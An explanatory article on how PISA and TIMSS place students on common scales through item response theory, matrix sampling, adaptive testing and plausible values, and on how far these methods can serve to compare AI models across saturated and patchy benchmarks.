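# PISA and TIMSS as models for comparing AI systems: how their scaling works and how much of it transfers

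## What are PISA and TIMSS, and why use them as a model for comparing AI systems?

PISA and TIMSS are international tests that compare what school students in dozens of countries know and can do. PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. It belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, tests fourth- and eighth-graders in mathematics and science. It belongs to the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), a cooperative of research institutions and government agencies. Students in each programme answer different sets of questions, and some questions change between rounds, but each programme reports results for every country and round on a common numerical scale for each subject.

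No scale for comparing AI systems is as well established as those of PISA and TIMSS. Developers test their models on different sets of questions and drop the sets that have become too easy, so nobody can directly compare the percentages they publish. Several research groups have therefore borrowed methods from educational testing.

### How the two programmes came about and how they work

Braun and Kirsch (2025), in *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts*, trace both programmes back to a pilot study that tested mathematics in six countries in the late 1950s. The IEA followed with a 12-country study in 1964. Its founders regarded the world's school systems as a natural laboratory, because countries taught differently and a common test could show which policies deserved closer study. Until then governments had mostly counted educational inputs, such as schools and teachers, and had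 no systematic way to compare outcomes. Further IEA studies led to the first TIMSS (the T then stood for "Third") in 1995, with 45 countries. The OECD created PISA in the late 1990s and first ran it in 2000, in 43 countries.

TIMSS has run every four years since 1995, directed by a study centre at Boston College. The eighth cycle, in 2023, included 64 countries. According to IEA's *TIMSS 2023 International Results in Mathematics and Science*, 359,098 fourth-graders and 297,262 eighth-graders took the test. PISA ran every three years until 2025, apart from a four-year gap before the 2022 round, and is now moving to a four-year cycle, K-12 Dive reports. The OECD published the PISA 2025 results on 8 September 2026. According to OECD figures, more than 760,000 students took part in 91 countries and economies, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds. ("Economies" are participants such as Hong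 Kong or a group of Chinese provinces.) A board of government representatives governs PISA, and the OECD contracts out the technical work. The Australian Council for Educational Research led the consortium for the 2025 round.

The two programmes measure somewhat different things. TIMSS is based on what schools set out to teach, and participating countries helped plan the content of its 2023 eighth-grade mathematics test so that it would reflect their curricula. That test had 204 questions, with 30% of the content in number, 30% in algebra and the rest divided between geometry and data. PISA is based on what young people will need outside school. The OECD defines proficiency in mathematics as the capacity to reason mathematically and to "formulate, employ and interpret mathematics" in real-world problems. Each round of PISA devotes most of the testing time to one of its three subjects, which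 was science in 2025.

Testing specialists call a single scored question or task an *item*, and the unobserved ability that a set of items is meant to measure *proficiency*. Ordinary examinations measure each candidate's proficiency, but PISA and TIMSS, as Braun and Kirsch stress, report only on groups, with results such as a country's average, the spread around it, and the gap between girls and boys. Each student can therefore answer a small part of the item pool, as long as a country's students together cover all of it. The results also have no consequences for the student. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, writes in the foreword to the 2025 results that students do not revise for PISA and that it does not affect their grades. But the results matter a good deal to governments. Germany's poor results in the first round, the "PISA shock" of 2001, set off a long programme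 of school reform.

### What a score of 500 means

A PISA or TIMSS score is a position on a scale, not a percentage or count of correct answers. The scale's designers had to choose its reference point and unit, much as Celsius chose the freezing and boiling points of water. For TIMSS, the IEA did this in 1995 by giving each participating country equal weight, setting the average at 500, and making 100 points equal to one standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students score within 100 points of the average. Analysts then tie each new cycle to the scale of the previous one, so the reference point stays in 1995 (IEA, 2024).

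The OECD also used 500 and 100 for PISA, but with a different reference group. According to *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)*, 500 is the average proficiency of students across OECD countries in the year each subject was first the main one tested: 2000 for reading, 2003 for mathematics and 2006 for science. The 100 points are the standard deviation among those students. A 500 in PISA and a 500 in TIMSS therefore refer to students of different ages, in different sets of countries, who answered different questions, so subtracting one score from the other gives a meaningless number.

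Because the reference point is fixed, the average can change over time. In 2025 the OECD countries averaged 482 in science, 461 in reading and 463 in mathematics, the lowest figures so far in all three. Mathematics had fallen by 22 points since 2015 and reading by 28. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students of about this age gain some 20 points in a year of schooling, but warns that this figure does not automatically apply to differences between countries. A fourth test, of computational problem solving, was new in 2025, and its OECD average is exactly 500, as expected in a scale's first year.

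The same tables show large gaps between participants. Four Chinese jurisdictions that report together (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) averaged 597 in science, and Rwanda averaged 317. The differences between neighbours in the ranking are often too small to be statistically significant. Macao had 541 points, Chinese Taipei 540 and Japan 538, and the OECD treats the three as statistically equal. The United States had 502 points, which is not statistically different from the scores of thirteen other systems, ranging from the United Kingdom at 511 to Belgium at 490. The US result carries a warning about incomplete responses from schools. TIMSS also reports a margin of error with each average. For Korea's eighth-graders in mathematics, IEA's *Average Achievement (Grade 8)* gives 596 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 590 to 602.

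Items also have positions on the scale, so a score can be described in words. In science, PISA's Level 2 begins at 410 points. Students at that level can give a simple scientific explanation of an everyday phenomenon and pick out the evidence in a graph that supports a claim. The OECD regards this as the minimum for taking part in society, and 74% of students across its member countries reach it. Level 5 begins at 633 points, and about 7% reach it.

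### Percent correct and its limits

An AI *model* is a trained program, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, that responds to a user's input. Researchers usually measure a model with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. MMLU, for many years the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. A model's score is normally the percentage of items it gets right. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of what AI evaluation and psychometrics have borrowed from each other, contrasts this simple averaging with educational and psychological testing, where analysts estimate the underlying trait and examine how each item behaves.

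Suppose Ana and Ben take different tests and each answers 60% of the items correctly. We can't tell who is more proficient, because one test may be much harder than the other. Suppose also that a school class took both tests and averaged 80% on Ana's and 45% on Ben's. Ben's test is clearly harder, at least for that class, so his 60% is the better performance. We can make this comparison because the class took both tests, and we could also make it if the tests shared some items. Even then, the percentages don't show how far apart Ana and Ben are, because Ana's 20 points below the class average on the easier test and Ben's 15 points above it on the harder one are not in the same unit.

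Giving everybody the same test works when the test-takers are fairly close in ability. When they are far apart, a test that suits some of them is useless for the rest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. School programmes have the same problem with low scorers. In TIMSS 2023, the IEA could not reliably estimate an eighth-grade mathematics average for Côte d'Ivoire because too many students scored too low for the test to measure them. To reduce the problem, the organisers handed out easier booklets more often in countries where they expected low scores, and harder ones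 more often in some high-scoring countries. They could do this only because students do not all need the same booklet to be placed on the same scale.

### Saturation

With AI models, the trouble is mostly at the upper end. A benchmark is *saturated* when the top scores are so high and so close together that it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common this is among 60 language benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divides the gap between the highest and fifth-highest published scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance and near 0 when the gap is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning an index of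 at least 0.7.

That count depends on how the index treats the number of items in a benchmark. Take a benchmark of 10,000 items on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. By default, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, here 100, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5, and the index is 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items counted, the standard error drops to 0.4 points, R rises to about 5, and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on their own data, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of "nearly half".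 The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models all scoring about 30% would count as saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues prefer to call that case stagnation, since better models may still spread the scores out.

Their other results bear on whether better design could prevent saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with secret items were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 had secret items, too few to draw a conclusion. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Saturation is not necessarily bad, since if a benchmark tests a task well, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task.

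Developers stop using a benchmark once leading models score near the top of it, however, which makes it harder to compare models over time. Several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the Indian models had their strongest results on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had published no score on either. Like Ana and Ben, the two groups could not be compared directly on those tests. Such gaps are normal. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, even after leaving out every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

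### Three questions about carrying the method over

PISA's records also have many gaps by design, and the OECD gets comparable results from them because the different test forms share many items. The a method rests on item response theory, which treats each answer as depending on both the test-taker's proficiency and the item's properties. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (2024) recommends the theory for AI because it accounts for item difficulty, which an average score does not. Whether the recommendation holds up depends on the answers to three questions.

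A single scale for AI systems makes sense only if the models that do better on one kind of item tend to do better on the others too. A scale can be calculated from almost any table of results, even when this isn't true. The OECD assumes it is true within each school subject and checks that against the data, but never merges reading, mathematics and science into one number. Ho and colleagues merge coding, mathematics, common sense and much else. They acknowledge that one number cannot capture all of a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity, to see whether the result would be informative.

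Comparisons between AI models may be less fair than comparisons between PISA students. Students sit the test under standardised conditions and have not practised for it. Developers of AI models know the public benchmarks, can work towards them for months, and choose which results to publish. Many of the scores in Ho and colleagues' collection also come from outside sources that generally did not run different models with the same supporting software.

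The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) uses o1 to show how hard benchmark scores are to interpret. The model had scored 0.893 on a harder version of MMLU, but according to the report nobody really knew whether that made AI ready for use throughout the economy. The report calls for "a PISA for AI". Its own first attempt borrows PISA's described levels but not its statistics. A group of 30 experts linked benchmark results to human abilities on five-level scales in nine areas, such as language and problem solving. The ratings stop at the end of 2024 and are out of date, but updating them would leave a harder problem. When a 15-year-old reaches 410 points in science, the description of Level 2 is a reasonable guide to what else that student can do, because the OECD based it on the answers of other 15-year-olds. A model may have reached the same score in a different way, and have gaps where no student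 has them.

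## How can test-takers who answered different questions be placed on one scale?

Item response theory models each answer rather than the total score. Bezirhan and von Davier, in *TIMSS Achievement Scaling Methodology*, trace the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1925 Thurstone plotted the percentage of children at each age who succeeded at each of a series of tasks. The curve for each task looked like a stretched S. It started near zero for the youngest children, rose quickly over a few years, and levelled off near 100%. Harder tasks had similar curves at higher ages. Item response theory replaces age with proficiency, written θ. Each item has a curve that shows how the probability of a correct answer rises with θ. All the curves share one θ axis, so analysts can estimate a student's θ from answers to any of the items.

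### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. In the Rasch model each item has a single parameter, its difficulty b, and the probability P of a correct answer depends only on the difference between θ and b:

P = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here exp is the exponential function. When a student's proficiency equals the item's difficulty, P is 50%. One unit above the difficulty it is 73%, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%. We can also turn the formula round, to find the proficiency that goes with a given success rate:

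θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P))

This solves the problem of Ana and Ben, who took different tests and each answered 60% of the items correctly. Suppose all Ana's items have a difficulty of −1 and all Ben's a difficulty of +1. The odds of a correct answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. Adding this to the difficulty of each test gives a proficiency of about −0.59 for Ana and 1.41 for Ben. The model also predicts how they would have done on each other's tests: Ana would have answered about 17% of Ben's items correctly, and Ben about 92% of Ana's. If each test had 40 items, the standard error of each proficiency estimate would be about 0.3, which is small compared with the gap of 2 between them.

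### Where the difficulties come from

The result depends on the −1 and the +1, which the example assumed. Suppose an analyst studies Ana's test and Ben's test separately, using only the students who took each one. Each analysis shows how the items and students on that test lie relative to one another, but neither shows how the two groups of students compare. If a group does badly, its students may be weak or its test may be hard, and the answers fit both explanations equally well. If the analyst set the average difficulty of each test to zero, Ana and Ben would both get 0.41, which is no better than comparing their percentages.

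Test-takers who answered different questions can be placed on one scale if they also answered some of the same items. Suppose Ana's and Ben's groups had a few items in common. In the analysis of Ana's group, these shared items are 1.5 units harder than the rest of the test, and in the analysis of Ben's group, they are 0.5 units easier than the rest. Since these are the same items, Ben's test must be 2 units harder than Ana's. If the analyst puts zero halfway between the tests, Ana's is at −1 and Ben's is at +1. This works only if the shared items are equally hard for equally proficient students in both groups, which PISA and TIMSS check item by item.

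Shared test-takers can also link two tests. In the earlier example, a school class averaged 80% on Ana's test and 45% on Ben's. If all its students were equally proficient, the formula would put the tests about 1.6 units apart. Students in a real class differ in proficiency, which pulls the averages towards 50%, so the real gap is wider. If proficiency in the class has a standard deviation of about 1.3, the gap is about 2. AI benchmarks rarely share items, but many models have scores on several benchmarks, so the link has to come from the models.

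### Discrimination, guessing and partial credit

In the Rasch model all the curves are equally steep. Real items differ in this respect, because some separate stronger from weaker students sharply and others hardly at all. PISA therefore uses the two-parameter model, in which each item has a discrimination a as well as a difficulty b. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

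P = exp(Da(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(Da(θ − b)))

where D is a constant, 1.7. The constant is a convention that brings the curve very close to one based on the normal distribution, which psychometricians also use. If a is 1 for every item, the model is equivalent to Rasch's.

If an item has a discrimination of 1, a student one unit above its difficulty has an 85% chance of answering correctly, and a student one unit below has a 15% chance. With a discrimination of 2 the chances are 97% and 3%, and with 0.5 they are 70% and 30%. A student whose ability θ equals the item's difficulty b has a 50% chance whatever the discrimination. However, according to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, PISA often uses a threshold of 62% instead of 50% when it describes what students at a given level can do. Items therefore appear somewhat higher on the published scale than their b.

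The two-parameter model also weights each correct answer in proportion to the item's discrimination. Robitzsch (2022) explains in *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data* that under the Rasch model, the estimate of θ depends only on the number of correct answers, if everyone takes the same items. Suppose a test has three items with discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A student who gets only the first two right has a weighted score of 1.5, and a student who gets only the last two right has 2.5. Both have two correct answers, but the second student gets a higher estimate of θ under the two-parameter model.

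On a multiple-choice item with four options, even a student who knows nothing has about one chance in four, whereas the curves described so far fall to zero. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) × (the probability under the two-parameter model)

With c at 0.25, a student whose proficiency equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%. TIMSS used this model for all its multiple-choice items up to 2019. Fishbein, Yin and Bezirhan report in *TIMSS 2023 Achievement Scaling Implementation* that, for the 2023 round, analysts first tried the two-parameter model on the new multiple-choice items and added c only where that model fitted badly.

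They cut back because the floor is hard to estimate. It shows only in the answers of students far below the item's difficulty, and an easy item has few such students. If the item also discriminates weakly, its curve falls so slowly that the floor is barely visible. Very different combinations of a, b and c can then fit the answers almost equally well. The floor can also make it impossible to estimate a student's proficiency. Any correct answer might be a lucky guess, so for some mixtures of right and wrong answers, the fit keeps improving as the assumed θ falls, and the best estimate is minus infinity.

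Some items allow partial credit, for example two points for a full solution and one for half of it. For these, both programmes use the generalized partial credit model, which applies the two-parameter curve to each pair of neighbouring scores. As proficiency rises, one point becomes more likely relative to none, and two points relative to one. Each step between scores has its own difficulty. For an item scored only as right or wrong, the model is the same as the two-parameter model.

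Analysts know neither the item parameters nor the students' proficiencies in advance, so they must estimate both from the same answers. *Theoretical Considerations on Scaling Methodology in PISA* (Okubo, 2023) describes how PISA does this. A program starts with provisional item parameters and calculates how probable each value of θ is for each student. It then finds the item parameters that best fit these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates hardly change. Each country has its own average and spread of proficiency, but the item parameters are the same for all countries at first. Analysts let them differ only where an item clearly works differently in some countries. The OECD also weights the answers so that every country counts equally in estimating the parameters of new items, whether it tested 4,000 students or 30,000.

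### Matrix sampling

TIMSS has hundreds of items, but an eighth-grader spends only 45 minutes on mathematics and 45 on science. The organisers therefore use *matrix sampling*, in which each student gets part of the item pool and the parts overlap. For 2023, they divided the items for each subject and grade into 14 blocks and combined the blocks into booklets. In a miniature version with three blocks, A, B and C, the booklets would be AB, BC and CA. Each booklet shares a block with each of the others, so all the items can be placed on one scale.

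Each student gets a randomly chosen booklet, so the gaps in the data are unrelated to students' proficiency, and analysts can ignore the items a student never saw. Without random assignment, a booklet that went mainly to good students could look easier than it is.

Item order also matters, since students get tired or run short of time. In PISA 2022, the share of correct answers in creative thinking was about 5 percentage points lower when a group of items came last of four than when it came first, and other subjects showed larger drops. Items that always came last would look harder than they are, so in subjects without adaptive testing, PISA uses a balanced design in which each group of items appears equally often in each position.

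Shared items also connect one round with the next. Fishbein and colleagues calibrated the 303 eighth-grade mathematics items from TIMSS 2019 and 2023 together, and 103 of these appeared in both rounds. In PISA 2022, 74 of the 234 mathematics items came from earlier rounds.

### Adaptive testing

Random booklets inevitably give some students items that are far too easy or too hard to reveal much about them. Ben would get 92% of Ana's items right, so under the Rasch model each of her items would provide only about a third as much information about his proficiency as one of his own. To measure the strongest and weakest students more accurately, the OECD introduced adaptive testing in reading in 2018 and in mathematics in 2022. Science was adaptive too by 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*.

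PISA adapts in stages, not after every item. In mathematics, a student starts with a core set of items. The computer scores the answers that need no human marker and uses the result to choose an easier or harder second set, and later a third. Students who do well are more likely to get difficult items later, but the sets share some items, which links the different routes through the test.

This routing undoes part of what random assignment achieved. If only strong students saw the hardest items, analysts would have no answers from weaker students to use in estimating the lower part of those items' curves. Strong and weak students would also have fewer items in common. The OECD warns that this could bias the estimates of both item parameters and students' proficiencies. Many testing programmes avoid the problem by calibrating their items in a non-adaptive trial beforehand, but for PISA that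 would have required a much larger trial with representative samples of students.

In 2022 the OECD sent a random 25% of students through non-adaptive mathematics paths, where earlier answers did not affect which items came later. This helped it collect more than 250 answers to every item in every country, from students across the whole range of proficiency. It needed that many to check whether an item worked the same way in a particular country as it did elsewhere. In reading, the computer overrode the normal choice for some students and gave them a set of items that did not match their earlier results. These students took a less suitable test, so PISA gave up some of the accuracy of adaptive testing to get more reliable item parameters.

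### What the models assume

Giving each student a single θ makes sense only if one proficiency accounts for performance on all the items, an assumption called *unidimensionality*. Bezirhan and von Davier regard algebra and geometry as similar enough to share a scale, but would expect a mix of mathematics, reading and motor skills to need several.

The models also assume *local independence*, which means that once we know a student's proficiency, knowing their answer to one item doesn't help us predict their answer to another. Analysts can then multiply probabilities, so a student with a 60% chance on each of two items has a 36% chance of getting both right. But if the second item needs the result of the first and adds only a trivial step, the chance of getting both right is close to 60%, and the analysis counts what is effectively one success as two. Okubo shows that the dependence also distorts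 the calibration. Answers to the two items correlate so strongly that the items appear to measure proficiency better than they do, and analysts overestimate their discrimination.

The OECD's analysts check both assumptions by examining the model's residuals. They take each answer, scored 1 or 0, subtract the model's probability of a correct answer, and divide by the standard deviation the model predicts. If the assumptions hold, the residuals are random noise, uncorrelated between items. A strong correlation between the residuals of two items points to a dependence between those items, and analysts can then score the pair as one partial-credit item. A pattern across many items suggests a second proficiency. In the 2022 creative thinking test, the strongest such pattern accounted for 7% to 14% of the variation in the residuals, depending on the country. The OECD saw some evidence of more than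 one dimension in a few countries, but judged that the results as a whole supported a single scale.

PISA revised its definition of mathematics for 2022 and added many new items, which might have measured something different from the old ones. To check, analysts fitted a two-dimensional model, with one proficiency for the old items and another for the new, and compared it with the usual one-dimensional model. The one-dimensional model achieved 99.8% of the two-dimensional model's improvement in fit over a baseline in which the items are unrelated. Analysts also used two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity. The two-dimensional model did better on the Akaike criterion, while the one-dimensional model did better on the Bayesian criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. Results on the old and new items correlated at between 0.91 and 0.99.

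The 99.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline is so unrealistic that any model with a general mathematical proficiency would beat it by a wide margin. The comparison was also designed to find differences between old and new items, not between areas such as algebra and geometry. PISA publishes separate subscales for different areas of mathematics. Students' results on them are highly correlated, but the OECD notes that countries, and boys and girls, often differ in interesting ways across them. A finding about 15-year-olds, who have learned these areas side by side at school, also may not hold for other test-takers.

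### Choosing the zero and the unit

Even when the assumptions hold, the answers do not determine which numbers to put on the scale. Suppose we multiply every proficiency and difficulty by 100 and add 500, and divide every discrimination by 100. Ana moves from −0.59 to 441 and Ben from 1.41 to 641, while their items move to 400 and 600. The product a(θ − b) stays the same, so every probability does too, and both versions fit any set of answers equally well. The same is true for any other positive multiplier and any other added number. Specialists call this *scale indeterminacy*.

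That is why PISA's designers had to choose the mean of 500 and the standard deviation of 100. Okubo explains that since 2015 analysts have carried this choice into each new round by holding the repeated items' parameters at their earlier values, which fixes the zero and the unit for everything else.

Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless. A country with 600 points is not twice as proficient as one with 300, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A scale for AI models also has an arbitrary zero and unit, so a new model's gain over an older one could be reported as 5 points or 500 without changing the predictions about which items each will solve.

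### How much depends on the model

Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't affect the predictions, but using a different type of curve does, and it can also change the distances between countries. Robitzsch measured this effect by scaling PISA 2009 data from 26 countries with eleven models. Besides the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models, the eleven included a four-parameter model with a ceiling below 100%, to allow for careless mistakes by good students. Several others had asymmetric curves, which approach 0% and 100% at different rates. Robitzsch estimated the item parameters from 500 randomly chosen students per country, applied them to each country's full sample, and converted each model's results to an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

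Country averages differed only a little across the eleven models. In reading, the gap between a country's highest and lowest average was 2.4 points for a typical country, ranging from 0.3 points for Sweden to 7.7 for Japan. The average gap was 2.8 points in both mathematics and science. Gaps of this size would not move a country from the middle of the ranking to the top, but they can change the order of countries with close scores. In science in 2025, for example, only three points separated Macao, Chinese Taipei and Japan.

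Robitzsch then compared the error from the choice of model with the sampling error, which arises because PISA tests only some of a country's students. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two are equally large. The averages across countries were:

| Result for a country | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
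| Score at the 10th percentile | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Including the model error widens the total margin of error by only about 3% when the ratio is 0.24, but by about 31% when it is 0.84. Statements about a country's best students or the inequality of its results therefore depend much more on the model than statements about its average. For example, South Korea's standard deviation in mathematics varied by 15.7 points across the models.

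These ratios depend partly on Robitzsch's decisions. He gave the Rasch model 27% of the weight when calculating the model error, and much less to the unusual models. With equal weights for all eleven models, the average model error for countries' mean reading scores rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.68 points. He also left out the students' questionnaire answers, which PISA uses in its official estimates and which might have made the models' results more similar.

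Specialists disagree about how to choose among the models. The two-parameter model fit much better than the Rasch model, the ordinary three-parameter model fit barely better than the two-parameter model, and two less common three-parameter models fit best. Robitzsch still prefers the Rasch model for comparing countries because it counts every item equally. The experts who assemble a test decide how many items to include on each topic, and the two-parameter model can override that decision because it estimates item weights statistically and can give some items several times the weight of others. He adds that anyone who prefers the two-parameter model for its better fit should, by the same reasoning, prefer the three-parameter models that fit better still.

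This is a good argument against deciding by fit alone, but it does not prove that equal weights are right. An item with low discrimination has little to do with the proficiency that the other items measure. Giving it full weight follows the designers' plan but adds noise to the scores.

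## How do students' answers become a country's score?

With item response theory, analysts can estimate a student's proficiency from any set of calibrated items. In PISA and TIMSS, though, each student answers too few items in a subject for that estimate to be precise. Suppose every student in a country answers 25 items of suitable difficulty, and their proficiencies have a standard deviation of 1 on the Rasch scale, reported as 100 points around an average of 500. Each student's estimate then has a standard error of 0.4, or 40 points. A student with an estimate of 500 could easily have a true proficiency anywhere between 420 and 580, and PISA's proficiency levels in science are only about 75 points wide.

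This hardly matters for the country's average, because the errors of thousands of students largely cancel out. But the errors also make the estimates vary more than the true proficiencies do. The standard deviation of the estimates is √(100² + 40²), or about 108, so the country looks more unequal than it is, and a shorter test would exaggerate the inequality further.

Analysts could correct for chance by pulling each student's estimate towards the country's average, since a very high result probably includes some good luck. This gives the best single estimate for each student, but the estimates are too close together, with a standard deviation of 93. The OECD warns that estimates that are optimal for individual students can give seriously biased results for populations.

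PISA and TIMSS therefore use *plausible values*, which are random draws from the range in which a student's proficiency probably lies. In the example, this range has a standard deviation of 37 points around the best guess. The random draws restore the spread that was lost when the best guesses were pulled towards the average, since √(93² + 37²) is again about 100.

| What the analyst uses | Standard deviation | Students above 650 |
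|---|---|---|
| True proficiencies | 100 | 6.7% |
| Estimates from the answers alone | 108 | 8.2% |
| Best guesses, pulled towards the average | 93 | 5.3% |
| Plausible values | 100 | 6.7% |

### Calibration and blank answers

Analysts produce plausible values in three steps. They first calibrate the items, and from then on they treat the item parameters as exactly known. During calibration, they also have to decide how to treat blank answers. In PISA 2022, a blank answer counted as wrong if the student answered a later item, while items left blank at the end of a part of the test were treated as if the student had never been given them.

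TIMSS used to count both kinds of blank as wrong when estimating proficiency. For the digital test in 2023, Fishbein and colleagues ignored the blanks and added an indicator of whether the student had answered everything, which they treated as one more item. Leaving blanks now lowers a student's estimate only to the extent that students who leave blanks tend to be weaker. When the researchers re-estimated countries' 2019 averages with the new procedure, most changed by less than two points, but a few changed by up to four, mainly because of the new rule for blanks.

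### The latent regression

In the second step, analysts estimate how proficiency depends on students' backgrounds. The model is

θ ~ N(Γ′y, Σ)

Here y is a list of numbers describing a student's background, and Γ contains the weight of each number. Γ′y is the proficiency the model predicts for students with that background. N is the normal distribution, or bell curve, and Σ describes how widely these students' proficiencies spread around the prediction. Analysts usually model several subjects at once, so θ contains one proficiency per subject, and Σ also describes how strongly proficiencies in different subjects correlate among students with the same background. Specialists call this a *latent regression* because nobody observes the proficiencies it predicts. A program looks for the Γ and Σ that make the students' actual answers most probable.

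The background data protect comparisons between groups. Across OECD countries in 2025, girls scored 30 points higher than boys in reading. If analysts pulled all students' scores towards one common average, as in the example above, that gap would shrink to about 26 points. With gender in the model, they pull girls' scores towards the girls' average and boys' scores towards the boys' average, and the gap stays at 30. The same applies to any other groups researchers might compare, so PISA includes nearly all the answers from the student questionnaire, along with the time students took over the items and their schools' average results.

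That makes too many variables, and many of them overlap. Analysts therefore use *principal component analysis*, which combines the variables into a smaller number of uncorrelated components, starting with those that capture the most variation. For 2022, the OECD kept enough components to cover 80% of the variation, but no more than one for every 15 students, so a country with 6,300 students could have up to 420. TIMSS aims for 90%, with a limit of one component for every 20 students, and enters some variables directly, including gender and the student's classroom.

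Both programmes fit the regression separately in each country. Bezirhan and von Davier give the example of parents' education, which strongly predicts students' performance but may be a stronger predictor in some countries than in others.

### Drawing the values

The third step combines the prediction with the student's own answers. Suppose a student's answers alone point to 560, with a standard error of 40, and students with the same background average 480, with a standard deviation of 80. The estimate from the answers has a quarter of the variance (1,600 against 6,400), so it gets four times the weight. Combining the two gives a distribution with a mean of 544 and a standard deviation of 36. This *posterior distribution* describes what analysts know about the student's proficiency from both sources. The plausible values are random draws from it, such as 571, 530 and 498.

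PISA 2022 drew ten values per student in each subject, and TIMSS 2023 drew five. The OECD also draws a new Γ for each of its ten sets, because the regression weights are estimates. Analysts then convert the values to the published scale. For eighth-grade mathematics in TIMSS 2023, the formula for the first set was 465.1 + 122.9 × θ, so a θ of 0.5 became a plausible value of about 527.

To get a country's result, researchers should calculate it ten times, each time treating one set of values as if it were the students' true proficiencies, and then average the ten results. Averaging each student's ten values into a single test score first would remove most of the random scatter, and the spread in the example would fall back to about 94 points. To correlate two subjects, researchers must also pair values from the same draw, such as the third value in reading with the third in mathematics, because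 values from different draws don't preserve the connection between the subjects.

### The margin of error

Besides sampling error, a country's result has *measurement error*, because the students tested answer only some of the items. Measurement error shows up as differences between the results from the ten sets. If U is the number of sets, the rule for combining the two is

total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/U) × variance between the sets

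Suppose there are ten sets, the sampling variance averages 9, and the variance between the sets is 1. The total variance is 9 + (1 + 1/10) × 1 = 10.1. The standard error is the square root of this, about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points on either side of the country's average. The factor 1 + 1/U allows for the error from using a limited number of random draws. With five sets, as in TIMSS, the total would be 10.2, so the number of sets makes little difference to the standard error of a country's average.

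According to the OECD, sampling error is generally much larger than measurement error, as in the example. Halving the sampling variance there would reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.4 points, while halving the variance between the sets would reduce it only to 3.1. Longer tests would therefore do little to make a country's average more precise.

### Samples, weights and replication

Sampling error is large because PISA samples schools first and then students within them. Students at the same school tend to have similar results, so the fortieth student from one school adds much less information than the first student from another. In science in 2025, 31% of the variation within an average OECD country was between schools. At that share, a country that tests 42 students in each of 150 schools would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, assuming a standard deviation of 100. The standard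 error would be 2.8 if the share were 10%, as it would be 5.8 if the share were 50%. Finland's share is below 10% and Germany's is 50% or more. If the country had instead picked its 6,300 students at random from the whole country, the standard error would be 1.3. Real standard errors are smaller than the calculation for sampling by school suggests, because the organisers first sort schools by characteristics such as type and region, and make sure that each kind is represented.

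According to the Scottish Government, larger schools had a higher chance of selection for 2025, and each selected school contributed up to 40 randomly chosen pupils. A school with 200 eligible pupils is twice as likely to be selected as one with 100, but each of its pupils is then half as likely to be among the 40. These effects cancel out, so all pupils have about the same chance of taking the test.

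In practice, students don't all have quite the same chance of being tested. Some countries deliberately test extra students from certain regions or language groups, and some invited students don't turn up. Analysts correct for this with *sampling weights*, which show how many students in the population each tested student represents. If only 32 of a school's 40 invited students take part, for example, each participant's weight might be multiplied by 1.25. This calculation assumes there is a population to sample from, such as a country's 15-year-olds, and a collection of AI models may not be one.

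No simple formula gives the sampling variance for such a complicated design, so the OECD estimates it by *replication*. Analysts pair similar schools and recalculate the country's result many times. Each time, they give one school in each pair more weight and the other less, using a different combination. The more the result changes, the more it depends on which schools were sampled, and the larger the sampling variance.

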